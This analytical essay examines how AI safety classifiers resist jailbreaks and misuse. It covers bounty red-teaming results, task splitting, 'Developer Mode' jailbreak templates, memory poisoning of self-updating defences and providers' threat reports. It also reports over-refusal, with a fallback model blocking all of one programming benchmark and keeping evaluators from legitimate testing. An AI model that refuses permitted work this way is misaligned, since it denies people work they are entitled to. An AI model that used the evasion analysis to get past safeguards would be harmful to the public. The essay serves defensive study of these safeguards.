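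The person who broke the final system reported spending only 30 hours on it. The average is much higher because it includes the time of people who found nothing. Someone who doesn't know how good he is at this should expect to need a time closer to the average when deciding whether to try. A gifted attacker may need a few days, and someone who copies a working method may need minutes. The Stackelberg model with a single cost function cannot represent differences this large. In Frankel and Kartik's model, such differences in gaming ability make a signal unreliable.

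The results also depend on the rewards. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the prototype test, or about $20 per hour of testing. Rational testers stop when further effort isn't worth the likely prize, so a programme like this shows how well a classifier resists people who stand to gain thousands of dollars. An answer also needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to earn a reward, so testers had little reason to look for a better one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. For the later rounds, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and added a bonus for more detailed answers.

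### How much worse the answers become

An attacker who gets past a classifier may still receive a poorer answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two attacks of the kind that had bypassed the earlier classifiers to harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when asked normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

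The questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under one attack and 49% under the other. These are rough estimates of w(y)/v, the share of an answer's value that remains after evasion. The 40% assumed in the earlier table of attackers falls within this range.

The two attacks may not be representative. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the wide gap between them suggests attackers can find methods that degrade the model's answers less. The test also measures reasoning on hard problems, and a model that can no longer solve those might still recall a recipe accurately. But Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work by Souly and colleagues (2024) and Nikolić and colleagues (2025) that also found that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers.

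The test of the prototype provides indirect evidence of the same loss. Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of the testers' prompts on a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% produced an answer that met the half-detail standard. They attribute this to testers changing the meaning of their questions to avoid being blocked. So in most cases the rewording alone kept the tester from getting the harmful answer, whether or not a classifier blocked the prompt. Refusal training reduced the success rate only to about 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

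The scores may overstate what successful testers obtained. Sharma and colleagues found that testers in the most serious reports had mostly exploited the grading, which did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from actionable instructions. They consider many of the high-scoring answers much less useful than an unguarded model's.

How much this loss matters depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with a task of N steps, all of which must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best tester got full detail on six questions in ten, so they assume a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%. Over five steps, the chance of finishing falls from 77% without safeguards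 to 27% with them. Over 50 steps, it falls by a factor of about 36,000. (Sharma and colleagues, who simulated the process, report a median of about 100,000.)

The factor of 36,000 for 50 steps assumes that the attacker has only one chance at each step. If he can repeat a failed step once, with the same odds, his chance of completing each step is 99.75% without safeguards and 94.7% with them, and the factor falls to 13. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and say that real non-experts could probably recover from some errors. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size depends mainly on the one-chance assumption, which none of the tests examined.

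### Partial success and misuse spread over many requests

Simon Willison objected on his blog to Anthropic counting only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Such methods did exist, since more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, and four contained answers to the hardest.

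Sharma and colleagues defend the universal-jailbreak standard by arguing that non-experts making a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to most of their questions and couldn't check the answers themselves. That argument is reasonable for a long technical process, but it doesn't apply when one good answer is enough, such as a convincing fraudulent letter. A developer who wants to stop fraud therefore can't rely on a low count of universal jailbreaks.

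Sharma and colleagues used several questions and added up everything each tester obtained. This measured how much of a task one person could complete with several different methods, which scoring individual prompts misses. But every question was openly forbidden, so the result provides little evidence about harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests. The benchmark by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tests that case, and Llama Guard 3 did only slightly better than guessing on it.

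Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures whether an assistant with software tools carries out harmful multi-step tasks. In tests by Le and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate on these tasks from 42.6% to 3.0%. The contrast between the two benchmarks fits the theory of task splitting, because in AgentHarm the guard receives the whole task.

### Whether paid testers resemble real attackers

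Tests with paid experts may make a classifier look weaker than it would be in practice, because most people who might misuse an assistant have neither the skill of an experienced red-teamer nor 30 hours to spend. Anthropic gives two other reasons. In the demonstration, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although in practice it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

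The usual reply is that attackers don't need the experts' skill because they can copy a method once someone has found it. On this view, how many hours the first success takes matters more than how few people could achieve it.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because a method can spread only if it keeps working long enough for others to copy it. Sharma and colleagues note that none of the successful attacks on the prototype used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. Attackers there therefore needed someone to find a new method. If the operator notices a new method and blocks it within a day, most people who would have copied it will be too late. The operator may not notice it for months if the finder shares it only with a small group, but then few people benefit. The danger is greatest when a small group is enough to carry out a serious attack.

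Paid testers may also be less dangerous than real attackers in some ways. They have no use for the answer beyond winning the prize, and many are not specialists in the relevant field. A chemist might be able to use a partial answer that a layperson couldn't. None of the tests measured this difference, because the grader scored an answer the same way regardless of who received it.

### Defences that update themselves

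Le and colleagues built a defence that learns from attacks without retraining. After each conversation, the system calls the same language model again to judge whether the assistant did something harmful. If so, the model writes a general rule describing what to look for and how to respond. When a later request resembles a stored rule, the system adds that rule to the assistant's instructions.

The next table shows the success rates of the two adaptive attackers on HarmBench for three assistants. The middle column gives the lowest rate with any of the four other defences compared.

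| Assistant and attacker | No defence | Best other defence | Self-updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

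The self-updating defence has the lowest rate in every row, but most of its large gains are on the assistant that was easiest to attack. On Kimi K3, it beats the best alternative by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. It also does much better on DeepSeek-V4-Flash than Han and Zhu's defence did on an earlier DeepSeek model, perhaps because general rules cover more rewordings than remembered prompts do, but the attackers and test conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

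The effect on harmless use was modest. The assistant's score on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, compared with 57.5% under Llama Guard 3. Its score on a different set of everyday tasks didn't change.

In performative prediction terms, this defence is a form of retraining. It keeps rules from earlier attacks even after those attacks stop, so it avoids the two-wording cycle. However, the rules could pile up and block more and more benign requests.

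The design creates two other weaknesses. The defence learns only from harm that the judge recognises, so it gains no rule from an attack disguised well enough to fool the judge. Users also influence the future classifier. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted misleading experiences in the memory of systems that learn this way. An attacker who did the same to this defence might weaken it or make it refuse ordinary requests.

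The tests also gave each attacker a fixed number of queries per harmful request. Han and Zhu's attacker succeeded more often per try as its query limit rose, so testing at a single limit can't show whether a self-updating defence eventually gets ahead of the attacker or only slows it down.

### Classifiers that state the intent they infer

Ferrao and colleagues instead trained a classifier to write down what the user seems to want before it judges the request. In the simplest of their methods, the classifier learned from annotators' descriptions of intent to produce a description followed by a label. It clearly outperformed one that learned to produce only the label. Training it to prefer the annotators' descriptions over its own mistaken ones improved it further.

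Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, gave the best average result on five public test sets. The classifier received no reward if its label was wrong. If the label was right, the reward depended on how well its description of the intent matched the human one. For comparison, Ferrao and colleagues trained another version that also described the intent but was rewarded only for the correct format and label. This separates the benefit of describing the intent correctly from the benefit of just being told to describe it.

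The improvement extends to some disguised requests. In the researchers' error analysis, the new classifiers identified some harmful requests with cover stories that the simplest version had missed, and accepted some harmless prompts that it had refused because of a suspicious word. About 70% of the prompts selected for annotation were tagged "adversarial" in their source dataset, so the classifiers were trained on many disguised requests.

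But the five test sets are fixed, and their disguised requests were not written in response to these classifiers. Llama Guard 3 also did well on requests disguised in advance, yet it hardly hindered AutoDAN-Turbo.

Stating the intent could still make adaptation harder. An attacker would have to write a request whose most plausible purpose is innocent, which takes more thought than avoiding a few words and may produce a less useful answer. But if the application shows the stated intent to users, adaptation could become easier, because they would learn which impression to correct. Pooling would still defeat this method, since a fraudster who copies a fraud investigator's request also conveys the investigator's intent.

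## What is observed in deployed assistants and real traffic

Attackers' methods change over months, which is longer than most red-teaming programmes last. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied this change in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. Assistants and attacks have both changed a great deal since then, and the dataset covers only one type of jailbreak, a reusable text with a slot for any harmful question. A typical one tells ChatGPT to act as if it were in a made-up "Developer Mode".

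### Retraining on a detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They retrained another detector every week on labels assigned by the previous week's version. With false alarms held at 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the fixed detector. Retraining on human labels did no better.

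Training a detector on its own labels works when attacks change slowly. Most of this week's jailbreaks then resemble last week's closely enough for the current detector to recognise them. The next version trains on these and learns their new phrases, so it can recognise later variants that the original would have missed. The table gives miss rates at a 1% false-alarm rate and shows that the method needs a good initial detector.

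| Detector | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model trained, one month of human labels to start | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Whole model trained, one week of human labels to start | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Only a final layer trained, one month of human labels to start | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

The bottom row most closely resembles the probes that some developers run on an assistant's activations. Piet and colleagues ran most of these variants only once, so the small increases in the lower two rows may be due to chance. But human labels clearly helped in every row, while the detector's own labels helped only in the first.

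None of this tests attackers' best response to the detector. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't write prompts to defeat it. All the prompts are older than the detector, so the data would have been the same whatever it blocked. The data's sensitivity to the detector is therefore zero, which trivially satisfies the main condition of the convergence theorem. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were adapting to ChatGPT's refusals, just as the spammers in Brückner and Scheffer's archives were adapting to other filters.

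Part of the timeline is also a reconstruction. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are copies of 76 texts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten texts at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and inserted harmful questions from other datasets. The sample therefore reflects which jailbreaks were popular on the site, not what people sent to an assistant. Because votes accumulate, a text can stay in the sample after people have stopped using it, which would make attacks seem to change more slowly than they did.

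A detector that trains on its own labels is seriously weak against attackers who do respond, because any prompt that gets past it enters the next training set as benign. In the earlier example with two wordings, a classifier that blocked A would label the attackers who moved to B as harmless, and retraining would confirm the mistake. The classifier would then be stable even though every attacker got an answer. The weekly retrained detector also performed poorly on unfamiliar attacks, catching only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from its data.

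A realistic base rate would also make the labels less accurate. One in six prompts in this dataset is a jailbreak, so with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 99.5% of the prompts that the detector labels as jailbreaks are jailbreaks. If only one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, about 91% of those labels would be wrong at the same false alarm rate. Retraining on them could make the detector block more harmless prompts of the same kind.

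To find unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests a prompt's effect. When an assistant gives a harmful reply, the detector replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others, one at a time. If a small test model then produces at least five different kinds of harm, the detector classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. An attacker can't easily evade it, because a text that stops eliciting harmful answers is no longer a universal jailbreak. But it can't detect someone who asks one harmful question in more innocent words, since that prompt contains nothing reusable.

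### What users do after a refusal

The earlier examples used assumed values for how many malicious and benign users give up after a refusal. Two recent works study closely related questions but measure neither number.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) includes real conversations in which people ask again because they didn't like the first answer. One user asked for prompts for designing phone wallpaper, then sent the same sentence again with the word "Best" added. Another asked for 20 more ideas and told the assistant to "make them creative", then asked for 20 more. Neither was responding to a refusal, but the examples show how little effort a second attempt can take. They also suggest that some ordinary users won't give the explanation that would help a classifier recognise a harmless purpose.

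*Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses a language model to simulate what users write next in a conversation. In one variant, the simulated user rephrases a harmful request and is instructed not to add a harmless justification. In another, the user only signals that they are still thinking. Because the researchers decide which kinds of reply occur, these simulations can measure how well an assistant handles each kind, but not how often real users send it.

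### What banned users asked for

OpenAI's threat reports describe what some malicious users did after a refusal, but only for accounts that the company later banned. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI's models consistently refused openly malicious cyber requests, and the activity the company observed generally consisted of "otherwise innocuous requests" whose results the users probably used elsewhere.

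OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* includes a case study of the task-splitting strategy described earlier. The model refused direct requests for malware from a Russian-speaking operator with several accounts. The operator then mostly asked for pieces of code that could serve as building blocks.

Another user responded to a refusal by turning to a different task. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the user still had the model polish status reports on the same campaign, which suggests that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's plan. In terms of manipulation cost, the user settled for an answer worth much less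 than the one he first wanted. The status reports also gave OpenAI evidence about the wider operation that it would not have had if the user had left after the refusal.

In both cases the user changed the content of the request, not just the wording. That doesn't show that rewording is rare, because a successfully reworded request looks harmless, which gives the developer less reason to investigate it, and publishing the wording would help other attackers.

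Many other requests from banned accounts needed no disguise. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) generated social media posts, and also asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. A romance-scam network in Cambodia used it for logos and tax advice, according to Infobae. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see the group creating campaign material.

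Not all of these should be counted as evasion. A person who runs a scam also has ordinary office work and may ask for help with it without considering how a classifier would react. Logs support the claim that a classifier caused the change only when they show a refusal followed by a different request, as in the malware case. The operator faces the same difficulty whether or not a classifier caused the change, because honest users send the same requests.

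### Vetted users and one model with two sets of safeguards

Providers now base decisions on who is asking as well as what they ask. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, but Fable is available to everyone and has additional safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations, so it can fully answer some prompts that Fable refuses.

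OpenAI offers vetted cyber defenders a similar arrangement, called Daybreak Blue, for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released the same month. Defenders routinely write proof-of-concept exploits to show that a security flaw is real, but these exploits are also useful to attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Vetted users still can't get help with everything, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate set of advanced cyber tasks.

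Those gaps also roughly measure what an honest defender loses by not being in the programme. With standard access, she gets almost no help with exploits, whatever her purpose or wording. She can avoid that loss by proving who she is through vetting.

Vetting works better than asking users to state their profession because an institution's approval is much harder to get than a sentence is to type. Typed claims still have some influence, as Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. But vetting verifies only an identity and a stated use, and does not verify what the user intends. OpenAI plans for risks including compromised accounts and use outside an approved scope, and it requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security.

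### Falling back to another model

A provider can also send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the previous versions, describes classifiers that sent flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers also sent it suspected attempts to collect Claude's answers for training a rival model. Anthropic told users whenever this happened.

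Falling back to a weaker model reduces what benign users lose to a false alarm. In the earlier example, a full answer was worth 4 to a wrongly refused user. If the weaker model's answer is worth 3.6 to her, she loses only 0.4 and has little reason to reword. An attacker who values a full answer at 10 and the weaker one at 4 would still gain 6 by getting past the classifier. Fallback therefore helps honest users more than it deters attackers, and it protects against misuse only when the danger comes from abilities the weaker model lacks. An attacker can also see immediately from the notice to users whether a rewording has worked.

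At launch, Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions. That upper bound is far above the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham's system refused, though a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover many more topics. The figure combines benign and malicious users, so it is not a false-alarm rate. If fallback occurred in 5% of sessions and one session in 1,000 were malicious, at least 98% of the affected sessions would be harmless, even if the classifiers caught every attacker.

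*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A low average fallback rate across all sessions can therefore hide a complete loss of access for one kind of legitimate work. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

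### Judging the account as well as the request

Providers also look for evidence that builds up across conversations. OpenAI plans for users who split a harmful task across sessions, accounts and products. It reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, usually with automated systems and sometimes with people. It may then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. Repeated attempts at something forbidden can count as evidence, so users who reword a refused request many times may attract scrutiny.

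An account's record can also change how the model answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's training lets the company apply a stricter refusal boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's monitoring systems also consider more context for these users. An attacker who tests wordings on a new account may therefore learn a rule that no longer applies once the account is flagged.

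As a hypothetical example, suppose an operator closes any account after five refusals, and each rewording of a prompt has a 1% chance of getting through. An attacker then has about a 5% chance of success per account, so he needs about 20 accounts on average. Without the limit, he could make the same 100 or so attempts from one account. Whether needing 20 accounts is a serious obstacle depends on how hard it is to open or buy them.

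Honest people who use the assistant heavily would sometimes reach the same limit. Someone who sends 200 requests a month, of which the classifier wrongly refuses 1%, has about a 5% chance of being refused at least five times. If she works in a sensitive field and the rate is 3%, the chance is about 72%. Real refusals tend to cluster, so these figures are approximate, but they show why closing accounts automatically would be risky. OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as a coarse tool and offers vetted access partly for this reason.

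Linking requests to people isn't always possible either. Business customers who build OpenAI's models into their own apps can attach an identifier for each end user. If they don't, all the people using an app may look like one account. OpenAI also reports that some API requests lack a persistent conversation identifier, so its monitor for unauthorised actions by the model can't join them into a full sequence. A system that looks for tasks split across several requests would probably have the same problem.

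Keeping records long enough to detect attacks spread over many requests reduces privacy. Anthropic requires all traffic on its most capable models to be retained for 30 days, partly to detect these attacks and partly to identify false alarms. Some independent evaluators withheld confidential test prompts because of this policy, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Companies with trade secrets might do the same.

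### What outsiders can't see

Providers publish far more about their safeguards than about the traffic those safeguards act on. According to the web page for OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Outsiders can't calculate a detection rate from this count because they don't know how many networks were active. If 50 were active, detecting 40 would be a rate of 80%, but if 4,000 were active, it would be 1%. A rise in the count could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

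OpenAI built its main safety evaluations from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the published error rates don't represent average traffic. An outsider therefore can't multiply these rates by the number of users to estimate how many people the assistant wrongly refuses or wrongly helps.

True labels are scarce even inside the company. In the malware case, OpenAI had evidence from outside the conversations because the accounts' users posted about their activities in a criminal group's Telegram channel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts and led to a website of copied academic work and a broader operation behind it. Such evidence is much better than a guess based on a prompt, but investigators can't gather it for millions of requests. False refusals are especially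 hard to count because usually nobody checks what happened to a refused user who never complained.

Offenders' accounts of their own work are also unreliable. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, the internal reports in the October 2026 investigation appeared to exaggerate the campaigns' effectiveness. Those internal reports are good evidence that the operations existed, but poor evidence of how much harm the assistant helped to cause.

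The largest gap in threat reports is the attackers who were never caught. Banned users are a selected group, and they probably include many who took few precautions. An operator who feeds reports on his own covert campaign into a company's chatbot is easier to find than someone who asks a few careful questions and leaves. A threat report can therefore show that a method of evasion exists, but not how common it is or how well it works for skilled attackers.

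A user may also continue with a plan after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom limit themselves to one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Infobae reports that the Chinese operation used locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, alongside ChatGPT. If a refused user takes the same request to a model on his own computer, the first provider's logs will contain one refused request and no further attempts, as they would if he had given up.
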